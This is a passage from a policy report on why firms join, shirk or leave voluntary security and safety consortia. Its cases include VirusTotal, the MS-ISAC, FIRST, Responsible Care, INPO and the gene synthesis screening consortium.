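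It is less clear why SentinelOne and Cylance came back, since both had said losing the verdicts did them no harm. They may have said this to reassure customers. They may also have worried about how their absence looked. Anup Ghosh, head of the security company Invincea, told SecurityWeek that a vendor that avoids both VirusTotal and independent tests is "not willing to stand by your product". If customers thought the same way, a vendor that stayed out would have lost sales as well as data.

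Palo Alto Networks had helped found the Cyber Threat Alliance two years before the dispute. A company's general attitude to sharing is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will contribute to a particular scheme.

The older vendors had pushed for the rule, and SentinelOne suspected they were trying to shut out competitors. Trend Micro, one of those vendors, replied in TechBeacon that the rule only enforced the original bargain. Both views have some merit. SentinelOne had benefited from other companies' work, but the rule required contributions in a form that suited conventional scanners, and SentinelOne says VirusTotal at first had no way to connect a system that needs to watch malware run. The dispute may also have hurt customers. Andreas Marx, who runs the testing company AV-TEST, predicted that products cut off from the verdicts would detect fewer threats.

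The rule is still in force. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) introduced new prices, with a free data feed and discounts for contributors. Security vendors that contribute no detections don't appear in any of the tiers, so they can't pay instead of contributing.

### Do quotas produce worthless submissions?

A common objection to contribution rules is that members will send whatever is easiest to find, because the consortium can count the addresses they submit but can't easily tell whether those addresses help anyone. Members then have to sort through more data to find what is useful, and honest contributors may see less reason to contribute.

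The Cyber Threat Alliance scores submissions on more than their number. An address that the alliance already has earns nothing by itself, so a member can't fill its quota with old ones. Context earns extra points, and Daniel said in 2017 that the alliance would adjust the scores as it learned what members found most valuable. The alliance also attributes each submission to the member that sent it, according to SonicWall's *Strength in Numbers*, so a vendor's closest competitors can see if it regularly sends poor submissions.

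A vendor could meet VirusTotal's rule with a scanner that simply repeats what other scanners report. Copying is harmful because if one scanner flags a harmless program by mistake and nine others copy it, the mistake looks like a consensus. Vendors had long complained about copying, and Reuters had reported that at least one victim retaliated with sabotage. VirusTotal tells vendors not to copy one another's detections without checking them. The independent reviews also help, since a tester can run a new scanner without access to the others.

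These measures probably stop the lowest-effort submissions, but they can't show whether a submission is true. Two thousand harmless addresses would earn the same 10,000 points as two thousand malicious ones, at least until another member checked them. The scores also favor quantity. A careful report on how a new criminal group works might help members far more than a thousand addresses, but with one new observable and six pieces of context it would earn only 65 points.

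But schemes without quotas have the same problem, as the complaints about AIS show. Daniel told SC Media in *For threat sharing to work, fewer organizations should do it* (2021) that earlier initiatives tended to collect poor data because organizations contributed very uneven effort. A quota that rewards new and well-explained data seems better than no quota, but no one has published a comparison of the two.

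### A proposal to pay for sharing through insurance

A consortium could also reward members with money. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (Liu, Zafar and Au, 2013) proposed that FS-ISAC, the banks' center, sell insurance to its members. The paper begins with a break-in at Heartland Payment Systems, a large US payment processor, that became public in January 2009 and closely resembled an attack the retailer TJX had reported in 2007. Heartland was a member of FS-ISAC, but the lessons of the earlier attack evidently hadn't reached it in a form it could use.

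Liu and colleagues blame the way consortia charge for membership, since a bank pays the same fee whether it shares everything or nothing. They use a model to predict what happens under different fees:

- If membership is free, only the bank with the most to gain shares, and the others free-ride. In some conditions nobody shares.
- If larger banks pay more and get more information in return, free-riding continues, and even the bank with the most to gain may do it.
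- If banks pay for the amount of information they request, and the price rises in step with the total supply, nobody shares. A bank's budget then buys the same amount of information however much the members supply.

Under the proposal, an insurance premium replaces the fee, and every insured member gets full access to the shared information. All members pay the same premium, which equals the average of their expected losses from break-ins. Suppose ten similar banks each expect to lose $1 million a year. Each pays $1 million, which creates a fund of $10 million. If two banks then lose $9 million and $3 million, the fund can't cover the whole $12 million, so it divides what it has in proportion to their losses and pays them $7.5 million and $2.5 million. The fund can't go bankrupt. (In a quiet year the same formula would pay victims more than they lost, so the scheme needs a limit on payouts.)

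When ten banks share insurance and split the cost equally, each bank gains when the others become safer. If one bank's warning reduces the group's expected losses by $500,000, all ten premiums fall by $50,000, including its own. A bank also has a reason to reveal a break-in, because it can't claim for the loss otherwise.

An equal premium would be unfair to small banks. Suppose that without insurance a large bank expects to lose $1.8 million a year and a small bank $0.2 million, and that sharing would halve both losses. The average loss, and so the premium, would be $0.5 million, which is more than the small bank expected to lose without insurance. Liu and colleagues would therefore have the large bank pay the small bank half the difference between their original expected losses, or $0.8 million. The large bank then pays $1.3 million in total and the small bank receives a net $0.3 million,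 leaving each $0.5 million better off than before.

According to the model, the scheme ends free-riding and leads to the amount of sharing that is best for the whole group. One reason to doubt this is that a member gets back only its own part of the savings it creates. In the earlier ten-firm example, a warning cost $3,000 to share and was worth $9,000 to the other firms. Insurance would cut the sender's premium by $900, which is enough to make it share a malicious address but not an account of its own mistakes. In a group as large as FS-ISAC, which had more than 7,000 members in 2010, a bank that saved the others $1 million would see its premium fall by about $143.

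The scheme also weakens a bank's reason to protect itself. Suppose a bank could spend $100,000 on security and reduce its own expected losses by $300,000. Without insurance, this is worthwhile. With insurance shared among ten banks, its premium falls by only $30,000, so the bank doesn't spend the $100,000. The same effect appears in Liu and colleagues' equations, and it partly explains why sharing does so well in them, because members that spend less on their own protection have more to gain from each other's warnings.

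Liu and colleagues also simulated 100 firms over ten years. Losses were sometimes higher in the first few months, because premiums used up money that firms would have spent on security, and then fell steadily. But the simulation assumed that all insured firms would share and that what they shared would prevent later attacks. It therefore shows how sharing could reduce losses but doesn't test whether insurance would persuade firms to share.

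FS-ISAC doesn't appear to have adopted the idea. Its 2025 chart of member benefits still lists different services for different tiers, whereas the proposal would give every insured member full access. Liu and colleagues admit that the chance of a break-in and the value of information may be hard to estimate in practice, and that the scheme might need a government subsidy at first. A large bank would also have to pay its smaller competitors every year, which must be hard to propose to its board.

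### What each method costs in lost members

Any method of discouraging free-riding may also discourage firms from joining. The table compares the main options.

| Method | Effect on free-riding | Firms it is likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution rule | Strong, if someone checks quality | Firms with little data, or with data in an unsuitable form |
| Fees that rise with size | None by itself | Few, if small firms pay little |
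| Anonymous submission | None, and it makes free-riders harder to identify | Hardly any |
| Small trusted circle | Strong, because silence is noticeable | Most newcomers |

Consortia with tiered fees keep the most members. The state and local governments' center passed 5,000 members under the paid model it introduced in 2025, according to the Center for Internet Security's *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*. The Cyber Threat Alliance, which has a quota, has reported no more than a few dozen. Much of that gap reflects how many more local governments there are than large security vendors. VirusTotal provides better evidence of how a contribution rule affects membership, because the same companies can be compared before and after the rule. The four companies that Reuters named stayed away for three to fourteen months, then all complied.

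Anonymous submission should appeal to a bank that is afraid of revealing a break-in. But members can't judge a report as easily if they don't know who wrote it, and nobody can apply a quota to members whose contributions are anonymous. The consortium's staff could instead record who sent each report and remove the name before sharing it, which would let them count contributions without telling competitors which bank was robbed. This works only if members trust the staff, and in a small sector competitors may guess the bank anyway.

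Small groups don't need a scoring system to discourage free-riding. The Congressional Research Service thought informal networks could do it by dropping members who only take information. It also thought these networks could be more flexible than an ISAC, though they might lack its technical capabilities. FIRST, a much larger group, tries to preserve some of this by requiring two members to vouch for a newcomer. But a group of old acquaintances may leave out the companies that know something new. The vendors that VirusTotal cut off in 2016 were young companies, and some of them had different ways of detecting malware.

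A consortium can set different rules for different members. VirusTotal requires scanners only from companies that sell scanning products, and lets individual researchers use the public site for free. This fits Daniel's view that most organizations are bad at producing technical threat data and shouldn't be asked to. A quota of 10,000 points a day would drive almost every hospital out of Health-ISAC, but the center could require data from any security companies among its members and let the hospitals pay a fee to read it.

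## Why do members leave, and why do consortia close or merge?

Some members leave a consortium when the price goes up, and others leave because they no longer want what it offers. A consortium may also exclude members for legal or political reasons, or dissolve and hand its work to a larger body. The people involved rarely explain these decisions fully, and a tight budget is often the easiest reason to give.

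### What happened when the MS-ISAC began to charge

The best evidence on price comes from the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which serves US state and local governments. Federal money had kept its membership free for about 20 years. The Trump administration called its services redundant, withdrew $10 million in March 2025 and let the remaining funding end on September 30. CISA, which had provided the money, described this as the "planned end" of its agreement with the Center for Internet Security (CIS), which runs the MS-ISAC.

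CIS introduced fees in June 2025 and raised them when the funding ended. The lowest fee, for governments with annual budgets under $25 million, rose by $500 to $1,495 a year, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CIS head John Gilligan said at the time that about a third of states were on the way to signing up and the other two thirds were "saying it's too expensive".

The table shows the membership before and after, using figures from Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026).

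| Members | When federal funding ended | Mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States and territories | 56 | 23 |
| Other bodies with their own membership | 18,518 | About 2,700 |
| Local bodies covered by a state's membership | – | 2,895 |
| Total | 18,574 | 5,618 |

About 30% of the members stayed, but far fewer chose to pay. More than half of those remaining are local bodies whose state pays for them. About 2,700 have their own membership, which is about one in seven of the bodies that used to belong for free. 254 small governments get a discount or still pay nothing. In the first half of 2026, the Center for Internet Security celebrated reaching 5,000 members, just over a quarter of the old total.

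Many of the others made no clear decision to leave. In June 2026, thousands of local governments had neither canceled nor started paying, and CIS had begun removing them, starting with those that used few of its services.

The MS-ISAC seems to have lost a much smaller share of its information than of its members. In October 2025 Gilligan acknowledged that losing members might slightly reduce the quality of what it produced. Eight months later, the flow of data from members' computers and network sensors had fallen only slightly, and he told Cybersecurity Dive that the threat information was as good as before. He had an obvious reason to reassure customers, but the claim is believable because a free service attracts many members that contribute nothing, and one or two suppliers provided most of the data on AIS, the government's own exchange.

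Members that left gave different reasons. Washington State blamed its budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky reviewed its security programs and decided that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment". Some of the states that called the fee too expensive may also have meant that membership wasn't worth the price. Members that leave lose the warnings and may also look worse to insurers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that insurers consider ISAC membership when they assess a local government, although participants in the 2010 ENISA study had said that belonging to a group didn't by itself make insurance cheaper.

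Companies would probably react differently to a new fee, because they can usually find $1,495 without a legislature's approval. Some states had already passed their budgets for the year when they learned of the fee. From August 2025, governments also could not spend federal cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC membership. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) reports that FEMA, which manages the grants, later let governments use them to buy individual services through a membership organization, but not to pay a membership fee that bundled services. An undated press release, the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, announces that governments can now use the grants for membership too, so this restriction seems to have ended.

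Unlike banks, local governments also had reason to wait because their state might pay for their membership. The MS-ISAC promised refunds to any that joined and later got coverage from their state, but many still waited. Counties also don't compete with each other for customers, so the MS-ISAC's losses don't show how a firm would weigh the benefit its membership brings to a rival.

AIS, which charged no fee, lost about two thirds of its non-federal participants between 2020 and 2024, so a consortium can lose members on this scale for other reasons. In the MS-ISAC's case, however, the timing leaves little doubt that the fee was the main cause.

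Many state budgets start on July 1, so CIS hoped that more states would pay for memberships over the summer of 2026. Few did so for their local governments. In June, fifteen states were paying for memberships that covered all their localities, and the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) put the number at sixteen in November.

### How ICASI became part of FIRST

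ICASI, the small group of technology vendors, ended in a much friendlier way. Cisco, IBM, Intel, Juniper Networks and Microsoft founded it in 2008. Microsoft announced it from FIRST's annual conference that year, in *News from FIRST 2008* (2008), and said it would give the big vendors the secure forum they lacked for sharing sensitive information about threats that affected several companies' products at once.

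ICASI's founders limited its scope to global threats that involved several vendors, rather than every product flaw. Some outsiders thought it was too narrow from the start. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Big Five IT Vendors Announce Focus on Security*, the analyst Charlotte Dunlap welcomed the group but wanted it to admit resellers and large corporate customers too, because they had practical experience to contribute.

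Over the next 13 years, ICASI coordinated its members' responses to many security incidents. It also produced resources that outsiders could use, the best known of which is probably the Common Vulnerability Reporting Framework, a standard format for describing security flaws. ICASI also drew up principles for a joint incident response plan and helped write guidelines on how vendors should coordinate when disclosing a flaw they share.

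On May 28, 2021, ICASI became part of FIRST's special interest group for product security teams, which handle flaws in their own companies' products. ICASI dissolved as a separate organization and transferred all its assets to FIRST. The announcement, Help Net Security's *ICASI integrates into FIRST PSIRT SIG to enhance the incident response industry*, gives the aim as "securing broader participation across the global community". ICASI's chair, Klee Michaelis, said its members were already taking part in FIRST's activities.

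Both reasons make sense. If 30 companies build a flawed component into their products, five of them can't agree on a release date that protects everyone's customers without involving the other 25, so a group with this job will tend to outgrow its original members. A vendor that belongs to two bodies also has to send people to both, even if they discuss much the same things. ICASI and FIRST had been moving closer for years. As early as 2014, according to the University of Fribourg, ICASI had proposed that FIRST set up its own special interest group on vulnerability disclosure.

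People who announce a merger seldom mention that the smaller body was short of money or volunteers. The 2021 announcement of ICASI's merger into FIRST includes no membership figures, so it is unclear whether ICASI was growing or shrinking when it dissolved. It is also unclear how much its members gave up. In a group of five large vendors, each could discuss an unpublished flaw with only four others listening, and a wider group has more people who might leak it. The members gave up little if FIRST lets a few vendors work on a sensitive case privately.

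### Members that FIRST shut out

FIRST has grown by absorbing ICASI and admitting new teams, but it has also had to exclude some. In May 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker, on a list that barred it from doing business with American companies. The US government maintained that Huawei helped China spy through its equipment, which Huawei has long denied. That September, after taking legal advice, FIRST suspended Huawei's membership.

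In a statement quoted in FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*, FIRST said that it regretted the suspension but that changed export rules had left it no choice. FIRST's executive director, Chris Gibson, said that companies such as Huawei should be able to take part in the forum, and FIRST promised to work with both Huawei and the US government to resolve the problem.

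When FIRST suspended Huawei, the company lost access to the special interest groups where members discuss threats and to FIRST's automated platform for sharing information about malware. TechNode (2019) pointed out that the suspension could also put a vast number of Huawei's users at risk, because their vendor no longer received other members' warnings.

FIRST called the suspension temporary, but it seems to have lasted. The directory of TF-CSIRT, a European association of response teams, lists Huawei's product security team as "No Member" of FIRST since September 2, 2019, in an entry last updated in November 2025. TF-CSIRT itself turned the team down for accreditation in August 2020 and again in December 2024. The same entry lists the team as a full member, since January 2021, of AfricaCERT and OIC-CERT, networks of response teams in Africa and in Islamic countries. So Huawei kept cooperating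 with other teams, but its exclusion moved some of that cooperation to a separate group.

The IEEE, a large American engineering association, restricted Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, which angered many Chinese scientists. It reinstated them once the US government clarified that export controls did not apply to its publishing, the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* reports. FIRST presumably couldn't use the same argument, because its mailing lists are open only to members, unlike a journal, which anyone can read. Keeping information among members makes membership worthwhile, but it also leaves a consortium more exposed to laws on who may receive technical information.

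The second wave of suspensions followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. TF-CSIRT acted within days, and its directory lists RU-CERT, a Russian national response team, as suspended on February 28. FIRST suspended Russian members about a month later. On March 28 the Russian security company Kaspersky (2022) announced that one of its teams had received a letter from FIRST "notifying that its membership has been temporarily suspended". CovertAction Magazine, which is fiercely critical of US foreign policy, reports that FIRST also suspended the Bank of Russia's response center, RU-CERT and several Russian security companies, and excluded teams from Belarus.

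In its statement, Kaspersky argued that impartial cooperation between experts from different countries is the basis of the whole field, and that the suspension called "the fundamental principle of trust" into question. Kaspersky didn't repeat FIRST's reasons for the decision.

Trust could also justify excluding the Russian teams. A team that defends Ukrainian power companies would have good reason to stop posting warnings to a list that Russian teams can read, whatever it thinks of the individuals on it. FIRST then has to choose which members to lose. Excluding the Russian teams probably loses fewer contributions overall, but it also makes a company's place in FIRST depend partly on how its government behaves, which the company can't control. FIRST doesn't appear to have announced the return of any suspended Russian or Belarusian team.

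### Baidu and the Partnership on AI

Baidu, the Chinese search company, left the Partnership on AI in 2020, though no law forced it to. The Partnership is broader than a security consortium: it is a non-profit through which companies, researchers and campaign groups discuss the responsible development of AI. When Baidu joined, the Partnership said that having its first Chinese member made the group more global. Baidu was still the only Chinese member when it left.

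The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, said that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook as its reason for leaving and hoped to resume its membership in 2021, according to the report quoted on Slashdot (2020). In a statement that IndiaAI reproduces, Baidu said that it shared the Partnership's vision and was discussing renewal.

The dues seem too small to be the whole explanation. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) estimated them from the Partnership's projected revenue of $8.1 million and its 23 for-profit members. Even if those companies supplied all of the money, the average would be about $350,000 each. That average is roughly 0.002% of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion.

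The suspected reason was politics. Paul Triolo of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told Wired that "the whole issue of China and AI became a hot potato" after Baidu joined. If politics was the reason, Baidu may have concluded that membership of a mostly American forum on AI ethics was no longer useful because it could cause trouble with the Chinese or American government.

Neither explanation has been proved. Companies cut even small optional expenses in a bad year, because the manager who has to find savings looks at one department's budget, not the company's total revenue. But a member that leaves over politics or purpose also has reason to blame its finances, since that offends nobody and makes it easier to rejoin later. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart unless someone inside the company reveals the real reason.

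### Exits that only a government notice records

Most departures get no press coverage, but US law creates a partial record for some groups. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, companies that do research together can register their venture with the two federal antitrust agencies. Anyone who later wins an antitrust suit against a registered venture can recover only their actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. To keep this protection up to date, the venture reports changes in its membership, and the government publishes them in the Federal Register, its official daily journal.

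The AI Infrastructure Alliance, a group of companies that make tools for building AI systems, filed notices of this kind. (It is separate from the AI Alliance.) In April 2023, according to the Federal Register, five companies joined and two, Neuro and DataRobot, left. Artefact of Paris, Comet ML of New York and Aporia of Tel Aviv withdrew that July. The Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2023) lists these three withdrawals but gives no reasons for them.

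Five exits in two filings could be a sign of trouble in the group or ordinary turnover among young companies. The notices don't show which, because they list a company that disliked the alliance's direction the same way as one that ran out of money or forgot to renew. They also don't show whether a company had contributed anything before it left.

A list of membership changes does not show why members left. MLCommons, an association that develops tests for AI systems, reported changes that took effect in October 2025. PRIA's *AI Alliance Adds Global Players, Ditches Others Quietly* (2026), a summary on a policy-tracking site, attributes them to the wrong organization in its headline. "Ditches" also implies that the group threw the companies out, while the text describes companies from China, Canada and Europe as having "stepped away". The list is no evidence that this was another case like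 Huawei's or Baidu's, though the tension between the US and China could easily lead a reader to think so.

The dates are also only approximate. The government published one MLCommons notice 13 days after its filing in August 2025, but took nearly three months to publish the AI Infrastructure Alliance's July 2023 filing. The records also leave out groups that never register, and they don't show when a member keeps paying its dues but stops sending anyone to meetings.

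## What happens to voluntary programmes when the harm falls on the public?

Firms have less reason to join a voluntary safety programme and follow its rules when the harm falls mainly on the public. A bank that ignores its consortium's warnings may lose its own money, but if a chemical company puts off repairing a valve, many of the people who breathe the leak live outside the plant. Programmes in such industries therefore depend on other incentives, usually reputation or fear of regulation, and sometimes pressure from insurers or customers.

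Suppose a chemical company could make a repair for $2 million. Without it, the company can expect to lose $1 million in fines and lost production, and its neighbors can expect $10 million of damage to their health and property. Other chemical companies can expect to lose $5 million, because the public blames the whole industry and lawmakers tighten the rules for everyone. The company comes out $1 million ahead by skipping the repair, but its competitors would gladly pay for it, or set up an association that makes the company do it.

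King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, call this shared standing a reputational commons, by analogy with a fishery that many people use and nobody owns. They also point out that while people who want to save a fishery have to protect the fish, a trade association can protect its members by working on public opinion instead of the problem. In the example, a $1 million advertising campaign that calmed the public would save the competitors their $5 million without fixing the leak for the neighbors.

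### Who joined Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

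The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much. It also graded its own progress each year. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

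The motive for the program hasn't changed much. The council's chief executive, Chris Jahn, told 3E that an incident at any chemical company, member or not, "gives us a black eye".

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants report their own emissions, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its number of employees and branch of the industry. They measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognized its name or brands.

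In 1990, 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care. They tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than the others, which makes sense if the industry's reputation matters most to its most visible firms. They were also dirtier than other firms in the same branches, and more of them were in dirty branches. King and Lenox see this as a sign of adverse selection, since a firm that expects lawsuits and protests has the most to gain from the program's good reputation.

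But firms entered the program through an association that dates from 1872 and that companies had long joined for its lobbying. A heavy polluter had good reason to want a lobbyist well before 1989. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 resembled the existing members, but they got the lobbying too. The data show that members were dirtier, but less clearly that the program attracted them. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully, as King and Lenox acknowledge.

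### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than comparable non-members. In their simpler analysis, members improved more slowly. When they allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The second method estimates the effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few firms did, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

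The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members' rate of improvement stayed the same. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have shifted activists' attention to companies outside it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, object that the earlier research did not properly account for which firms join. A company that finds it hard to cut pollution might join to get advice and still improve slowly, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. They therefore looked for factors that make a company more likely to join but don't directly affect the plant being studied. Political pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey, for instance, would give Dow more reason to join but wouldn't by itself clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana.

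In an early draft that used the better method and covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants still did not reduce their pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside the program. In several versions of the analysis, their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7–9% relative to the others. Later estimates put the relative increase in total pollution at about 16%.

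Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. Estimates for the same years suggest that members' plants had between 0.7 and 3 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year than they would have had outside the program, depending on the statistical method. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers. The company then has a selfish reason to follow the program's advice, much as a bank has a selfish reason to block a malicious address.

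Firms in the program had graded themselves, but from 2005 the association required members to get certificates from outside auditors. The change doesn't appear to have worked. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

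The reason may be what the auditors check. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes the voluntary audits that came before the compulsory ones. Auditors confirmed, for example, that a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but did not judge whether the plan would work. If the later certificates were similar, a company could earn one without reducing its emissions. The approach is still spreading. In February 2026, Canada's chemical association agreed to make the US certification model the only route for its members, according to the American Chemistry Council (2026).

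Certificates for management systems are sometimes useful, though. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its effect on the environment, and it doesn't set pollution limits either. Yet Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, find that companies that adopt it pollute less on average and comply better with government rules. Customers may be part of the reason. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their main suppliers would have to hold the certificate, so a supplier without one could lose its biggest buyer.

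### Programs that expelled members

An association can't do much to a member that ignores its rules. Fines may raise antitrust concerns, and a member that dislikes the pressure can resign. Expulsion is about the strongest penalty available, and an association that expels a member loses its dues.

Lenox and Nash compared the programs of four trade associations, using data on more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) summarizes the results. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

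Lenox offers expulsion as a likely explanation, but four programs are too few to confirm it, since they also differed in many other ways. The textile program, for example, was optional even for members of its association, and about a third of them took part. According to Nash, these tended to be suppliers of companies such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct. Clean firms could have joined to please those customers whether or not the association expelled anyone.

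Chemical distributors, which store and deliver what the manufacturers make, show how an association can become strict. Their association started its own program in 1991 and suspended several members that missed the first self-assessment deadline, all of which later complied and returned. In 1995 it expelled three companies for refusing an outside review of their written policies. It voted in 1998 to require on-site inspections, and then expelled nine more that refused them.

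The distributors accepted this partly because Responsible Care obliged manufacturers to check on the companies that handled their products. A distributor with a dozen suppliers could face a dozen different audits, and one inspection that all the suppliers accepted would be much less work. A distributor that refused any inspection risked losing its supply, since manufacturers could deal with somebody else.

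Nash notes that some manufacturers reportedly resigned from their own association when it pressed them to do more. They had less to lose than distributors, because few of their customers would have stopped buying and a company outside an association still benefits from most of its lobbying. Nash concludes that environmental codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their business partners. There is no good evidence that the stricter program reduced pollution, even among the distributors.

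### How every US nuclear utility came to belong to INPO

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 frightened companies that ran nuclear reactors. That year, US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and spread good practice. No law required them to join. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is now a member, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

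INPO membership is demanding. Gallier (2026) reports in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* that INPO has about 300 staff and some 60 people on loan from the industry. Its teams, which include experts from other utilities, visit each plant roughly every two years. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that about 13,000 people had served on these teams by 2010. The visiting experts often take ideas back to their own plants.

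INPO gives each plant a confidential numerical grade, but the utility's chief executive hears the criticism in person. INPO's board consists entirely of utility executives, so a chief executive who ignores a bad grade has to answer to peers. The secrecy presumably helps too, because plant staff can admit mistakes to inspectors without newspapers reporting them. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

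Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their collective insurance company considers a plant's grade when setting premiums. Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents, which in effect makes operators one another's insurers. Even a utility that runs its reactors well could have to help pay for an accident at another utility's plant, so it has a direct financial interest in how other utilities run their reactors.

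Utilities have to consider the regulator as well as the insurer. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. A utility that knows this can happen will probably take a private warning from INPO seriously. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to close plants, or delay opening them, until they had dealt with particular safety problems. INPO and the NRC also work together openly, and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) for the international treaty on nuclear safety.

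The utilities founded INPO voluntarily, but membership is less of a free choice today. INPO's standards go beyond what the law requires, and members lend it staff and give it far more information than they have to. Training is different, because the NRC requires approved training programs and relies on INPO's accreditation process to approve them. INPO's Jeff Place told Gallier that accreditation is the only thing INPO does that is tied directly to NRC rules. Membership is still formally optional, but a utility that left would have to explain its decision to its insurer and its regulator.

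The US nuclear industry's record has improved greatly since the 1980s. Back then, a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible power over a year, and automatic systems shut it down about seven times. By 2010 a typical reactor produced about 91%, and the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had dropped by a factor of six.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Utilities also had commercial reasons to improve. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million, so many of INPO's safety recommendations also pay for themselves. By contrast, a chemical company that cuts its solvent emissions may save little or nothing.

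After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended that the oil industry create a body modeled on INPO (NEI Nuclear Notes, 2011). The commission's co-chair, William Reilly, stressed that INPO complements government regulation rather than replacing it.

### Companies that make DNA to order

A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by mail. Scientists can rebuild some viruses from DNA, so a supplier that fills a dangerous order could help someone start an epidemic, and few of the victims would be its customers.

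Five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members agree to compare the genes customers order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms, and to verify customers' identities. If an order looks suspicious, an expert examines it, and the company may refuse it or contact the authorities. Members also keep records for years in case investigators need them. The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes, but outsiders can't easily check this.

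Screening costs money, partly because harmless sequences often resemble dangerous ones and someone has to check each false alarm. Suppose a gene costs $100, including $10 for screening. A supplier that skips screening can charge $90 and deliver sooner. Almost every customer is honest and gets the same DNA either way, so the cheaper supplier loses little business by staying out of the programme and may well attract customers, whereas a chemical distributor that refused inspection could lose its suppliers.

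Membership doesn't guarantee that a company will catch a disguised order. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, working with the FBI's knowledge, used simple tricks to disguise orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which they placed with 38 suppliers. Thirty-six suppliers, including members of the consortium, sent the fragments. Selling them was legal, and the suppliers may have been less wary because the customer looked respectable, but the result is still worrying because a criminal would also try to look respectable.

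AI has made disguises more sophisticated. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported using AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar. Screening software missed many of them. The developers updated their software, which then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The update only helps if suppliers screen and have installed it.

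US law has put only light pressure on suppliers to screen their orders. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded scientists to buy from companies that screen, which would have given suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but it didn't cover private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, and at that point no federal law required all suppliers to screen.

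### What the programs with high participation had in common

Measured by output, participation was high in all three industries.

| Program | Who took part | Who could make staying out costly |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Every US utility with a nuclear plant | Insurers and the regulator |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | About a tenth of chemical firms, with most of the industry's output | Hardly anyone |
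| International Gene Synthesis Consortium | Suppliers with about 80% of capacity, by its own estimate | Some customers, mainly those with federal funding |

A few large, well-known companies can bring most of an industry's output into a programme, because they suffer most when the public turns against the industry. Their joining doesn't bring in small or low-priced firms. INPO is the only one of the three programmes that includes every firm in its industry, and the only one backed by an insurer and a regulator. Full coverage matters a great deal when one outsider can do most of the damage. A terrorist needs only one careless DNA supplier, just as one racing firm was enough to ruin the agreement in the restraint game.

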